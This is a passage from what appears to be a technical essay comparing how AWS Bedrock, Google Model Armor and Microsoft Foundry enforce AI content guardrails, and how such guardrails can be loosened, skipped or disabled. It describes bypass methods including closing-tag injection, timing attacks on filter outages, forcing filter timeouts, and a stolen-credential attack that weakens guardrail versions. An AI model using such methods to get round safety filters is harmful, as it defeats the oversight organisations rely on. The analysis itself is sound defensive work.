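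Yet a table in Microsoft's guardrail overview describes the "low" threshold as "least restrictive" and "high" as "most restrictive", the reverse of what they do. An administrator who relies on the table and picks "high" for the best protection will get the weakest filter other than no filter at all. No precedence rule can correct this, because the central setting itself is wrong. Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* avoids the problem because its instructions call for the "Highest blocking" level.

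A Foundry customer attaches a guardrail to a model deployment, a model the customer has set up for use. At its 2025 Ignite conference, Microsoft also introduced guardrails for individual agents (Microsoft, 2025). These are still in preview and work only for agents built in Foundry's own agent service. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its model. If someone assigns the agent a guardrail, Microsoft says it "fully overrides" the model's. The central setting therefore holds only until a team sets its own, so the condition fails.

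The override replaces the model's whole guardrail, not just the controls the two guardrails share. For example, the model's guardrail might screen for violence and personal data, while a team gives its agent a guardrail that screens only for violence. Nothing then screens the agent's conversations for personal data, even though no one decided to turn that check off.

In one Microsoft example, the model's violence threshold is "high", the agent's is "low", and the agent has no violence controls for its tools. Foundry scans the agent's input and output at "low" and does not scan the tool traffic for violence. Going by what each level catches, the agent is stricter than its model on input and output, which is the opposite of what a reader would conclude from the "least restrictive" label.

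#### Audit without denial

Foundry also has guardrail policies, which set minimum controls for all model deployments in a subscription or a smaller group of resources. They use Azure Policy, Microsoft's service for checking whether cloud resources follow a customer's rules. The effects an Azure Policy definition can have include "Deny", which refuses to create a resource that breaks the rule, and "Audit", which allows it and records the violation.

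Microsoft's index of built-in Azure Policy definitions lists four for content filtering, all in preview. Microsoft writes that they "mandate" minimum levels or modes of filtering, but it offers only two effects for them, Audit and Disabled, so they cannot refuse a deployment. Azure Policy can do so in other cases, since the definition that restricts deployments to approved registry models can deny them.

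A team can therefore deploy a model with a lax filter and use it immediately. Azure Policy detects the violation only afterwards, as a log would, when it scans the subscription. The delay depends on the subscription's size. The Foundry portal then shows "Violations detected" beside the deployment, and someone with the right permissions can select "Fix now", which Microsoft says opens the deployment's guardrail settings for editing. The lax filter applies to every call until that person changes and saves the settings.

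The agent override also makes the audit less informative. According to Microsoft, a guardrail policy sets the minimum controls a *model deployment* needs to count as compliant. A team can keep a strict guardrail on the deployment and assign a lax one to the agent that uses the deployment. The deployment remains compliant, even though the filter that screens the agent's conversations is weaker than the policy requires.

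Companies can write their own Azure Policy definitions, and Microsoft's *Control model deployment with custom policies (classic)* shows how to use them to deny deployment of models the company has not approved. A similar definition might work for guardrails, since a guardrail is attached to a deployment through a named property that a policy could perhaps test. Like Amazon's condition key, it would compare names without examining the guardrail's contents. It also would not stop an agent's guardrail from replacing the approved one.

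Microsoft requires customers to keep the harm filters at the weakest threshold or stricter on deployments of models that Azure sells directly, unless Microsoft has approved them to turn the filters off. Its built-in policies don't let those customers impose a similar minimum on their own teams.

### A strict company and a lax team

Suppose the security office wants every violent message blocked, even mild ones, so o = 3. The support team finds this impractical and sets its own filter to block only the most severe messages, so l = 1. A customer then writes, "If nobody fixes this by Friday, I'm coming down there to break your windows." The classifier grades the message as medium, so the central filter would block it and the team's filter would let it through.

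Google's Model Armor has no filter category for violence, so the comparison uses the nearest one, "dangerous". Its thresholds measure confidence, not severity. In the Google cases, 3 stands for "low and above" and 1 for "high". These cases assume that the classifier flags the message with medium confidence and that the project has switched the Gemini integration from inspecting to blocking.

| Platform and what the team does | Setting that decides | Effective strictness | The message |
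|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: names a lax guardrail in its request | The stricter one | 3 | Blocked |
| Google: gives its project a lax custom floor | The project's | 1 | Goes through |
| Google: names a lax template older than the floor | The template's | 1 | Goes through; Google may report the template |
| Google: tries to save a new lax template under a strict project floor | The floor | 3 | Blocked, because Google refuses the template |
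| Foundry: gives its agent a lax guardrail | The agent's | 1 | Goes through |
| Foundry: deploys a model with a lax guardrail under a strict guardrail policy | The deployment's | 1 | Goes through; the portal reports a violation |

The Bedrock result assumes that the organization's policy applies to the support team's account and that no lower policy has replaced its guardrail. It also assumes that Bedrock checks the entire message, although an optional setting lets the caller mark only certain parts for checking.

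If the company's setting is lax and the team's is strict, all three platforms can block the message. They differ only in whether they let a team loosen the company's rule.

### The case for letting teams decide

The support team has a decent reason for its lax filter. Angry customers make threats, and the assistant fails the team if it refuses to process a message that someone at the company should read. A strict violence filter would cause similar trouble for a hospital that summarizes injury reports or a publisher of crime novels.

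Microsoft argues that companies should tailor guardrails to each agent's purpose rather than apply "a single default". Google likewise presents templates as a way to control individual requests, with the floor setting as a baseline.

The vendors can also point to false positives, which are harmless messages that a filter blocks by mistake. These are a persistent problem. Between January and October 2026, nine entries in Google Cloud's release notes announced changes meant to reduce them. Until the next improvement arrives, a team may need to loosen the filter to have a working product.

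All of this shows that teams need different settings, but not that each team should choose its own. The security office could set the support team's strictness to 1 and keep everyone else at 3. The condition would then apply to each team separately, with a different o for each, and no team could go below the value the office had set for it. AWS recommends a similar arrangement, with different policies attached to different parts of a company. Microsoft partly supports this by letting the person who creates a guardrail policy exempt particular deployments. It suggests exempting test environments and older deployments that cannot meet new requirements.

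The vendors have a stronger argument about the burden of requesting exceptions. A security office doesn't know every team's work, and a request may take weeks. Some developers will find another way to use a model while they wait. Security staff may also tire of the requests and weaken the filter for the whole company, which would be worse than letting one team weaken its own.

A union increases this pressure because no team can go below the shared setting. Without exceptions, o can be no higher than the strictest setting that the team needing the most permissive one can work with. In the example this is 1, because the support team has to read threats. AWS proposes layers, with a uniform baseline for the organization, additional controls for departments and further ones for applications. The company would set a baseline of 1 everywhere and add a filter of 3 in every account except the support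 team's. This works as long as somebody keeps the list of accounts up to date.

Combining guardrails can also increase false positives. If two filters each wrongly block 2 percent of harmless messages and their mistakes are independent, together they block nearly 4 percent (1 − 0.98²). But two copies of one classifier with different thresholds cause no extra errors, because the stricter copy already blocks everything the laxer one does. AWS also charges separately for each enforced guardrail.

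A team can often fix false positives with a narrower change than lowering the filter's threshold. In September 2026 Google began a preview of exclusion rules, which let a template ignore particular words, phrases or text patterns that trigger a filter by mistake. A software team could exempt "kill the process" and leave the rest of the filter unchanged. If the team writes the exclusion itself, it is still loosening the filter locally, which strictly speaking fails the condition. A reviewer can at least read the exclusion in a few seconds, though a pattern broad enough to match every message could effectively switch the filter off.

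Local override is reasonable where the company wants a default rather than a rule. Most teams probably never change a setting that works, so even a default will often stop the support worker who pastes in a letter without thinking. But when the company bans customer records, it needs the filter most when a team finds it inconvenient. On Google Cloud and Foundry, the company can still make the ban binding by removing teams' permission to edit floors, templates and agent guardrails. On Google Cloud, it would also have to retire every lax template, because the application developer chooses which template the request uses.

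## Which model calls are checked, and what happens when the check fails

Even a central filter that no team can loosen cannot check a call that never reaches it. Anderson required the check to run on every access. This is hard to achieve on a cloud platform because a program can call a model in many ways, and each vendor has connected its filter to only some of them. A company that bans customer records from AI models therefore has to find out which calls its filter checks and how much of each call it covers.

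### Bedrock's operations, regions and models

The condition key that lets an administrator require a particular guardrail works on four API operations that programs use to call Bedrock models: InvokeModel, Converse and the streaming version of each, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* (2025). たかくに (2025), an engineer at the Japanese firm Classmethod, tested the key by asking a model why the sky is blue. Bedrock refused to answer when the request named no guardrail, and answered when it named the required one. When the question also contained a word that the guardrail banned, Bedrock returned the preset refusal.

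The key applies only to the people and programs whose access policies include it. AWS's sample policies pair the permission with an explicit denial of all other guardrails, which overrides any other permission the caller has. Without that denial, a broader policy may still let the caller skip the guardrail. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* describes an audit rule that flags policies that allow model calls without a guardrail condition, including those that allow everything.

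The key also stops some of Bedrock's own services from working. InvokeAgent runs an agent, and RetrieveAndGenerate looks up documents and writes an answer from them. Each makes several model calls on the user's behalf, and Bedrock denies the calls that don't name the guardrail. AWS recommends giving callers a separate role for these services, which lets them work again but doesn't require the guardrail. This matters for a support team that wants answers from its complaints files, because it would use this kind of retrieval. Developers can attach a guardrail to an agent or a knowledge base themselves, as AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains, but the check then depends on the developer again. The newer central enforcement should avoid the problem because it adds the guardrail to every model call automatically.

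Central enforcement also has gaps. AWS divides its cloud into regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world. A guardrail works only in the region where it was created, so AWS tells customers to create one in each region where they want enforcement. If the company creates guardrails only in Frankfurt and Dublin and a developer calls a model in Ohio, the central guardrail doesn't run. The company can close this gap by blocking its accounts from using Bedrock in regions without a guardrail, which is also less work than maintaining identical guardrails in a dozen regions.

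Some models can't use guardrails, mainly embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can search it by meaning. If the company enforces a guardrail on every model, calls to an embedding model fail with a validation error, according to AWS. The company can avoid this by putting embedding models on the exclusion list, as AWS's sample policy does for two of them. But if the company builds a search tool for its complaints, it sends every letter in the archive to an embedding model, so the exclusion would let through far more customer records than the support worker could paste by hand. Whether this breaks the company's rule depends on what "an AI model" means in the rule, and whoever wrote it may well have been thinking only of chatbots.

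Bedrock guardrails also skip the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, which AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls reasoning content blocks. If an application displays this reasoning, a card number that the filter masks in the answer can still appear there in full.

### When the caller chooses what to screen

A prompt may include the developer's instructions, earlier messages and several pages of retrieved documents as well as the user's question. Screening all of this costs money, takes time and produces more false positives. AWS therefore lets a caller put tags around the parts that the guardrail should check. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* gives the example of a prompt with facts about a customer's account followed by two questions. The developer tags only the questions, and the guardrail ignores everything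 else.

This is a serious weakness for the company's rule on customer records. The support worker's tool could fetch a letter from the database and tag only "Please draft a reply", leaving the letter outside the tags. The developer might do this innocently, since AWS suggests leaving trusted material untagged and a letter from the company's own database looks trustworthy. AWS points out that the guardrail would still check the model's whole response, but by then the model would already have received the letter. AWS also warns that a user can deliberately leave harmful text outside the tags.

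A malicious user may also be able to exploit the tags. Each tag ends in a suffix that the developer chooses. If the suffix is always the same, a user who learns it can type a closing tag in the middle of a message, and the guardrail will not check what follows. AWS recommends a new random suffix for every request. Developers may still need tags, because the filter for prompt attacks doesn't work without them. Every other filter checks an untagged prompt in full.

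The security office can set a Bedrock policy that requires "comprehensive" screening, which ignores the caller's tags, or allows "selective" screening, which respects them. AWS calls comprehensive screening the safer default if the company doesn't want to rely on callers to identify sensitive content. Comprehensive screening is also needed to meet Anderson's requirement, because a checkpoint does not mediate every access if the governed program can choose what gets checked.

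AWS's sample policies are less strict than its advice. In a January 2026 draft of its enforcement guide, AWS told administrators to ignore callers' tags but included a sample policy that honoured them. The later syntax defaults to comprehensive screening, but the sample policy in AWS's guide sets system prompts to selective, so the guardrail does not check untagged system prompts. If an administrator copies the sample, developers can put customer records in those prompts without any screening.

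Microsoft has no tags for ordinary harm filtering, but the position of the text matters. In the Chat Completions API, a program sends the whole conversation with every call and labels each message as system, user or assistant. According to Microsoft, Foundry checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. This is adequate when a person types one message at a time, because each message is the latest when it arrives. But a program can write the earlier messages itself, and a violent passage inserted there would apparently escape the input filter. Two further checks look for instructions hidden in documents and for answers that the documents do not support. Both work on documents that the developer has marked with special delimiters.

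A Foundry caller can replace the deployment's guardrail for a single call by naming a custom guardrail in the request's x-policy-id header. So a company that has stopped its teams from editing guardrails also has to delete any lax ones that a caller could still name.

### Documents, recordings and agents built elsewhere

A customer's complaint may arrive as a PDF, a photograph or a telephone call. The filters were built mainly for text.

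Google's direct integration of Model Armor with Gemini models covers only the generateContent method, and only when the response is not streamed. Google Cloud says the integration cannot screen prompts that contain uploaded documents. If the support worker attaches the complaint as a PDF, Model Armor does not screen it, even if someone has switched the project's integration from inspecting, the default, to blocking. Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for office workers, does screen documents, but Google Cloud says it skips images embedded in them, so it would miss a letter that the customer photographed and saved inside a document.

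Model Armor's own API accepts text, documents and images, so a developer can fill these gaps by sending each file to the API before the model and having the application act on the result.

Google's direct integration also cannot mask personal data and let the request continue. Sensitive Data Protection may produce a copy of the letter with the card number removed, but Model Armor doesn't pass that copy to the model. In blocking mode, it blocks the whole request. This is safe, but a support team that gets a refusal for every letter containing a phone number will soon look for another way to do its work.

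Microsoft's filters cover the models that Azure sells directly, except audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. If a support centre transcribes its calls with Whisper, any card number that a customer reads aloud reaches the model without a content check. Foundry can filter the transcript if another program later passes it to a chat model. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter for personal data as analysing the model's completions. A filter that works this way can stop the model from repeating a customer's address, but not from receiving it.

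Microsoft says that Foundry's agent guardrails do not cover agents that a company built elsewhere, even if it registers them in Foundry's control plane, a central place for managing agents. Two preview features, including the one that looks for answers unsupported by their source documents, have no effect even on covered agents. They can still be turned on in an agent's guardrail, so an administrator who reads the configuration may see a control that isn't running.

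### Routes around the guardrail

These gaps concern calls that go through the cloud service, but people can also reach models without it. The support worker can open a personal chatbot account in a browser. A developer may have an unreported key, bought directly from a model's maker with a company card. Another department may work on a second cloud. Someone may download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on a company server.

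The vendors' filters can check some of this traffic. According to AWS, Bedrock's ApplyGuardrail operation screens text for models outside Bedrock, including those from OpenAI and Google. Google's integrations with Apigee and Agent Gateway cover models on every cloud. But AWS's filter works only if the application calls ApplyGuardrail, and Google's only if the traffic goes through the gateway, so neither can check calls that a developer routes another way.

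Companies have three main ways to close these routes.

**Network egress rules** control what traffic may leave the company's network. The company can use them to block every machine except its gateway from reaching the addresses of AI providers. This works best on servers, which usually need to reach only a few outside addresses, so the company can permit those and block the rest. Office laptops need access to the open web, so the company has to maintain a list of forbidden sites for them, which is always a little out of date. Rules based on addresses also can't distinguish a personal account from a company account on the same site. If an office program and its AI feature use the same address, the rules can't block the feature without blocking the program.

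**Denied permissions** can block model calls inside a cloud account. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* discusses using service control policies to restrict model access across an organization's accounts. The company could deny Bedrock to every role except the one its gateway uses. A developer who needs to rent servers for work could still run an open-weight model on one in the same account.

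**A single gateway that holds the keys** leaves applications, such as the chat tool, without a key to call a model directly. The company stores each provider's key on the gateway, revokes all the others and makes applications sign in to the gateway. But anyone with a credit card can buy a new key, and an attacker who breaks into the gateway gets all the keys stored there. The gateway also has to read everything it forwards. By default, the request guard in agentgateway, one such product, reads the system prompt, the messages and the results that tools return. It doesn't read the arguments of tool calls (the data a model sends to a tool) unless the administrator adds them.

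The three measures close different routes:

| Route | Egress rules | Denied cloud permissions | Keys only on the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's key on a company server | Closed | Open | Closed until someone buys another key |
| Personal account on a company laptop | Closed for listed sites | Open | Open |
| Personal account on a private phone | Open | Open | Open |
| Second cloud that the company uses | Closed if no one there needs its addresses | Closed if the company sets the same denials there | Closed if that cloud's credentials are also on the gateway |
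| Open-weight model on a company server | Closed only if the rules block the download | Closed only if the developer can't rent servers | Open |

The last route may matter little if the company's concern is customer records leaving its control, since a model on its own server may be the best place for them. The route matters more for a ban on weapons advice, because a person who wants such advice would choose a model without any filter.

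No technical measure covers the support worker's private phone. He can photograph the letter on his screen or retype it, and the call doesn't pass through the company's equipment. The gateway's logs can't show how often this happens. Network records would show visits to AI sites from company laptops but not from phones, and they can't distinguish a harmless question from a pasted letter. An anonymous survey could ask about phones, but it depends on employees admitting they broke a rule. If a company finds 50 people using unapproved tools in its network records and 200 in a survey, both figures could be right, and the true number could still be higher.

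Restricting the data is more promising than restricting the model. If the complaints system shows the support worker only the last four digits of a card number, he can't send the full number to anyone. Giving him an approved tool that works reasonably well also removes most of his reason for using the phone. False positives also do harm here, since each wrong refusal by the approved tool makes the unapproved one more attractive.

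### Text that arrives before the verdict

Even a filter that reads all of the text can finish too late. Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the text as the model produces it. A filter needs a passage long enough to judge, so either the user waits or the text appears before the filter has checked it.

Microsoft Foundry can check a response before sending it to the user or while sending it. By default, it buffers part of the response, checks it, and then releases or blocks it, so the answer appears in chunks. With the Asynchronous Filter, the user receives text immediately while the filter runs alongside, and the filter stops the stream if it finds a violation. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the forbidden content.

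In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and receives them word by word, unchecked. The filter flags protected material in a stretch of nearly 1,000 characters only after the user has received the text. A thousand characters is roughly 170 words of English, enough for a name, an address and a card number. Microsoft advises applications to remove the flagged text from the screen at this point. That helps if the user hasn't finished reading it, but a person may have copied the text by then, or another program may have acted on it.

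Microsoft acknowledges the trade-off. It suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, where speed matters and the application has other safeguards, and recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. At first, only customers Microsoft had approved for modified filters could use the asynchronous mode. Now any customer with permission to change the filter's configuration can turn it on.

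Microsoft says each point at which Foundry scans a request adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds, so an agent with all four scan points could wait up to 0.4 seconds for one round of checks, and longer if it calls several tools. An asynchronous filter removes this wait for streamed output, but it can only shorten a violation, not prevent one. This makes little difference to the company's ban on sending customer records, because the relevant check is on the prompt. It matters more for a ban on weapons advice, because the first 1,000 characters of an answer may already contain the harmful advice.

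### Permission withdrawn during a session

A check can also be out of date. Suppose the support worker moves to another department at noon, and the company withdraws his access to the complaints assistant while he has a conversation open. If the gateway looks up his permission on every call, his next message fails. If it looked him up once in the morning and gave him a pass that lasts until evening, he can continue all afternoon. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing an earlier approval applies here. The company can make the pass expire sooner, but each renewal adds work for the sign-in service and another moment when a failure there can interrupt everyone.

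Checking each call when it starts does not stop a call that is already running when its permission ends. If permission ends at noon, a long response that began at 11:59 may continue unless the gateway keeps checking the permission and can cut the stream. This is rarely a problem for a chat message that takes ten seconds, but it is when a single request starts work that lasts for hours.

The content rules can also change in the middle of a session. Suppose the security office adds a stricter violence filter at noon. Each new message sends the morning's conversation to the model again, but Foundry applies its harm filters only to the latest user message, so it doesn't check the older text against the new rule. With comprehensive screening, Bedrock examines the whole conversation each time and should catch older text that breaks the new rule. Screening the same text repeatedly costs money, so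 AWS suggests that developers leave conversation history untagged when a guardrail may already have evaluated it. Doing so relies on the earlier approval, which is sound only as long as the rules haven't changed.

### What the vendors do when the filter fails

Google and Microsoft both let calls through when their filters can't screen them. If Google's Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error or is not available in the region that handles the request, the platform skips the screening and continues. Google Cloud acknowledges that this "can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses". Microsoft says that if its filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering.

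When the check fails, Foundry returns the response with the ordinary success code and an error message that the contents were not filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for this message. An application that does so can discard the response, and so fail closed even though the service fails open. This protects the user from an unchecked answer but doesn't protect the customer whose letter was in the prompt, because the model has already processed the letter by the time the message arrives.

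Mistakes in the configuration have the opposite result.

| What goes wrong | What happens to the call | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Google: Model Armor is unreachable, has an error or is missing from the region | It continues without screening | Open |
| Google: the template named in the request doesn't exist in the region | It fails | Closed |
| Microsoft: the filter is down or too slow | It completes without filtering | Open |
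| Microsoft: the request names a guardrail that doesn't exist | It returns an error | Closed |
| Bedrock: the central policy contains a malformed guardrail identifier | All Bedrock calls in the organization the policy targets fail | Closed |
| Bedrock: an enforced guardrail includes automated reasoning, a kind of check that enforcement doesn't support | It fails | Closed |

The two kinds of fault are treated differently because an outage usually ends by itself, while a mistyped identifier stays wrong until somebody corrects it. If Bedrock let calls through whenever it couldn't find the guardrail, a typo could leave the whole company unprotected for months without anyone noticing, because everything would appear to work. Refusing the calls makes the error obvious within minutes. But one administrator's typo can then stop all of the company's applications that use Bedrock, so AWS advises customers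 to start with a few accounts and to monitor for invalid policies.

The Bedrock rows list only configuration faults. AWS's guides to central enforcement do not cover an outage of the guardrail service, so a company that needs Bedrock to fail closed during one should ask AWS whether it does before relying on it.

Google's treatment of regions without Model Armor is harder to defend. Model Armor's absence from a region is a lasting condition, much like a configuration mistake, yet Google treats it as an outage and lets the calls through. If a project ran in such a region, every call would go unscreened until someone noticed.

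Filters can also run out of capacity. Model Armor allows a project 1,200 calls a minute by default, and screening both the prompt and the response takes two calls. Google Cloud says blocking mode still reports quota problems as errors, which suggests that these problems do not silently disable the screening. On Bedrock, the central guardrail uses the quota of the team's account, so the security office can slow or interrupt a team's application by adding a guardrail the team did not ask for.

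### A thousand calls a day

The argument for failing open is that the application keeps working when the filter doesn't. An application that fails closed stops when either the model or the filter does. Suppose a company makes one million calls a day, spread evenly, and its filter works 99.9 percent of the time. The filter is then down for an average of 86 seconds a day, during which 1,000 calls arrive. The model answers those calls unchecked if the system fails open, while the callers get errors if it fails closed. If the model also works 99.9 percent of the time and fails independently of the filter, failing closed roughly doubles the number of failed calls, from 1,000 to 2,000 a day.

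Most of the refused calls would have been harmless. Assume that one call in 1,000 contains a customer record and that the filter catches 90 percent of them when it is running. The company then has 1,000 forbidden calls a day:

- **Failing open:** the filter misses about 100 while it is running, and one more gets through while it is down, for a total of about 101.
- **Failing closed:** the filter misses the same 100, and none get through while it is down.

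So the company refuses 999 harmless calls a day to stop one forbidden call. It would prevent ten times as many leaks by raising the filter's accuracy from 90 to 91 percent. On these figures, failing closed is worthwhile only if one leaked record does more damage than 999 refused calls. A support worker who gets an error can usually try again two minutes later, so failing closed may well be worthwhile when the leak would be serious, but it clearly isn't for a filter that blocks swearing.

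Averages don't show how bad a single day can be. At 99.9 percent availability, the filter is down for almost nine hours a year. If those hours come all at once, about 365,000 calls arrive during the outage. Failing open would let through around 365 customer records that day, while failing closed would leave the support team without its assistant for a full working day. Someone senior would then probably order the filter bypassed, so it is better to decide beforehand who may give that order and for which applications.

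The calculation also assumes that forbidden calls arrive at random, as they do when people paste letters carelessly. An attacker could instead make all his forbidden calls during the 0.1 percent of the time when the filter is down, so its high average uptime wouldn't stop him. On Foundry, he could find that time by sending a harmless test message every minute until a response included the error message that shows the filter is down. He wouldn't have to wait if he could make the filter too slow to finish, perhaps by sending it very long texts. Rules that somebody has a strong motive to break therefore need to fail closed, even where the averages favour failing open.

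A company can handle a filter outage differently for different calls. It can retry first, since many failures last only a few seconds, and Google Cloud recommends retrying with longer and longer pauses. Work that isn't urgent, such as summarizing last month's complaints overnight, can wait in a queue until the filter returns. The gateway can also run a simple check of its own while the classifier is down, such as a search for sixteen digits in a row, which takes a fraction of a millisecond. That check would block the support worker's letter until he deleted the card number, but would then let it through with the customer's name and address still in it.

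## Who can change or switch off a guardrail

If someone senior can order the filter bypassed during an outage, then somebody is able to bypass it on any other day too. Anderson's requirement that the checkpoint be tamper-proof allows this, because it only bars the people and programs the guardrail governs from changing it. Someone must be able to change the filter, since companies have to change their rules now and then. The support worker clearly shouldn't be able to edit the filter that reads his prompts. The security engineer who maintains the filter is a harder case, because she probably uses the company's AI tools too and can loosen the filter that screens her own prompts.

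### Six parties and their powers

People can defeat a guardrail by changing the rules for what it blocks, detaching it from a model or an account, or exempting a caller. The last two leave the rules unchanged, and an exemption leaves the guardrail in force for everyone else. The table shows who can do each of these on Bedrock when the company's security team has attached a guardrail to every account.

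| Party | Change the rule | Detach the guardrail | Exempt a caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | No | No | Can leave parts of a prompt unscreened, if the central policy honours tags |
| Application team | Only in its own guardrail | Only its own guardrail | Same as the caller |
| Account administrator | Only in the account's guardrail | Only the account's guardrail | Only from the account's own rules, for example by giving a role broader permissions |
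| Central security team | Yes | Yes | Yes, by account or by model |
| Cloud provider | Yes, by updating the models behind the filters | Could, since it runs the service | Could, since it runs the service |
| Model developer | Only what a new version of the model refuses | No | Only by supplying a model that refuses less |

AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* (2026) lists separate permissions for creating a guardrail, making a version of it, applying it and deleting it, and another for removing the guardrail that an account enforces on itself. A developer needs only the permission to apply the guardrail. If an administrator grants every Bedrock permission instead, the developer can also remove the account's guardrail.

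According to Microsoft, configuring guardrails on Foundry requires the Foundry Account Owner role or higher. A caller can still name a different guardrail in a request, so the role protects the contents of each guardrail better than the choice of which one applies. Customers cannot edit Microsoft's default guardrails, but an account owner can assign a different guardrail to the model, and the change takes effect immediately.

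### Four protections against change

The cloud platforms and the companies that use them protect guardrails in four main ways.

1. **Numbered versions.** On Bedrock, an administrator edits a working draft and then saves a version, which AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes as a snapshot. Nobody can edit a saved version. The organization's policy must name a numbered version and cannot name the draft, so an edit to the draft has no effect until someone saves a new version and changes the policy to use it. Foundry's instructions have the administrator edit the guardrail itself, which apparently changes it for every model and agent that uses it.
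2. **Refusal to delete.** A version that nobody can edit may still disappear, because deleting a Bedrock guardrail deletes all its versions, as AWS warns. By default, Bedrock refuses to delete a guardrail that an account or the organization enforces. AWS describes this refusal only for enforced guardrails, so a guardrail that a developer has merely named in an application may not have the same protection. Foundry refuses to delete a guardrail while any model or agent uses it. If the administrator removes a model from the guardrail, Foundry gives the model Microsoft's default guardrail.
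3. **Separation of duties.** The company can let one person save new versions and another decide which version the policy names. It can't divide permissions by version, however, because AWS applies access rules for a guardrail to all its versions. Anyone with permission to delete old versions therefore has permission to delete the current one too, and only the refusal in step 2 stands in the way.
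4. **Alerts.** Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* is a ready-made rule that raises an alarm when someone deletes or updates a guardrail, or removes or replaces an enforced one. Elastic, a software company, compares such changes to disabling a security tool. A narrower rule, Pedrinazzi's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted* (2026), detects only deletion, so it would miss an administrator who kept the guardrail and set every filter to its weakest level.

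Elastic's rule also has a gap. It watches four Bedrock operations, but the security office attaches its central guardrail through a different service, AWS Organizations. An administrator can edit the policy there, for example to exclude a model, without using any of the four operations. The company therefore needs a second alert for changes to that policy.

### What a stolen administrator credential defeats

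Suppose an attacker steals the credentials of an administrator who has full rights in the company's management account. The policy names version 7 of the guardrail. The attacker weakens the draft, saves it as version 8 and changes the policy to name version 8. Version 7 is unchanged, but no call uses it. Numbered versions don't stop this attack, though they do stop accidental changes and make it easy to restore the old rule.

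The refusal to delete an attached guardrail fails in much the same way, because an attacker can detach the guardrail first and then delete it. On Foundry, the attacker would move the models to a weaker guardrail and then delete the strict one, though the deletion does little more than slow recovery.

Alerts still work if the attacker can't silence them, but they arrive after the change. If the security office takes an hour to respond, customer records can get through the filter for an hour. The attacker may also be able to switch off model call logging, which AWS controls with a separate permission. The company would then know that someone had weakened the filter but not which letters had gone through. It should send its logs to an account that its Bedrock administrators can't alter.

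Separation of duties is the only one of the four that can stop the attacker, but it works better for one of the two roles than the other. If he steals the credentials of the person who saves versions, he can create a lax version 8, but calls still use version 7. If he steals the policy editor's credentials, he doesn't need a new version, because he can detach the guardrail, exclude the models he wants to use from it, or go back to an old version with weaker filters. So the company should require two people to approve any change to the policy. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended locks that need two keys for this reason, and gave the example of safe-deposit boxes. In practice, the company might let only an automated process edit the policy, and make that process wait for a second person's approval. Whoever administers the process can defeat it, so they become part of the trusted computing base.

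The damage is smaller if an attacker steals the credentials of a single account's administrator. The attacker can remove that account's own guardrail with one short request, documented in AWS's *DeleteEnforcedGuardrailConfiguration*, but the organization's guardrail continues to run. This is a good reason to enforce important rules from the management account even when every team is trustworthy. A published copy of Elastic's rule, detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened*, advises companies to let only a few administrator roles change guardrails. It rates such a change as medium severity, which seems low for a company whose guardrail is its main protection for customer records.

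### Exceptions that belong to the policy

A hospital that summarizes injury reports may need to turn off its violence filter. For models that Azure sells directly, customers can apply to Microsoft for permission through an online form. Government cloud customers have a separate form.

An exception is part of the policy if whoever has authority over the rule grants it and the checkpoint confirms on every call that it applies to the caller. Anderson's table handles exceptions this way, so letting one user read a secret file is consistent with the rule that keeps everyone else out. An exception becomes a security gap when people it was not meant for can use it, or when it stays in place after the reason for it has ended.

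By this test, Microsoft's approval is part of Microsoft's policy, but it can easily let programs bypass the customer's policy because Microsoft approves the customer as a whole. Suppose the hospital gets its approval and creates a guardrail without a violence filter for the team that handles injury reports. Foundry stores guardrails at the level of a "resource", which can contain many models, so another hospital program that uses the same resource may be able to name the unfiltered guardrail in its own requests. Microsoft's sample request identifies the caller only by an API key, which several programs may share. The hospital could keep other programs from using the unfiltered guardrail by giving the injury team a separate resource with its own keys.

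Model developers also relax safeguards for vetted users, such as security researchers who need a model's help to reproduce an attack so they can defend against it. Like the clause on lawful purpose, this exception depends on what the person will do with the answer, so the developer checks the person instead of the request. But after the check, the researcher may change jobs, lend someone their account or have it stolen, and the safeguards stay relaxed for whoever is using it. Developers can limit the damage by setting an end date for each approval and logging what vetted users do.

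The same goes for exceptions inside a company. If the security office lets the support team send unmasked letters to a model for two weeks while an engineer repairs the masking tool, the office should set the exception to expire automatically. Otherwise someone has to remember to withdraw it, and the support team has no reason to remind them.

### Who runs the machine

All of these protections work only if the person the guardrail restrains doesn't control the machine that runs it. On Bedrock, AWS runs both the model and the guardrail. A customer can send requests but never holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The customer therefore can't run the model without AWS's software around it.

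Whoever runs an open-weight model can remove its guardrails. The developer may publish a safety classifier alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave the classifier out or train the model further until it stops refusing. A licence may forbid both, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover the breach and go to court.

Open-weight models can still have effective guardrails. If the company runs one on its own server, its administrators can put a filter in front of it that the support worker cannot remove. The company, rather than the developer, then controls the guardrails, so it can enforce its own ban on customer records, but the developer can no longer hold the company to its ban on weapons advice.

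In a third arrangement, between these two, the developer keeps the weights secret but supplies the model to run on machines that someone else operates. The US military used Anthropic's Claude this way, and in 2026 the two sides went to court over who controlled it.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

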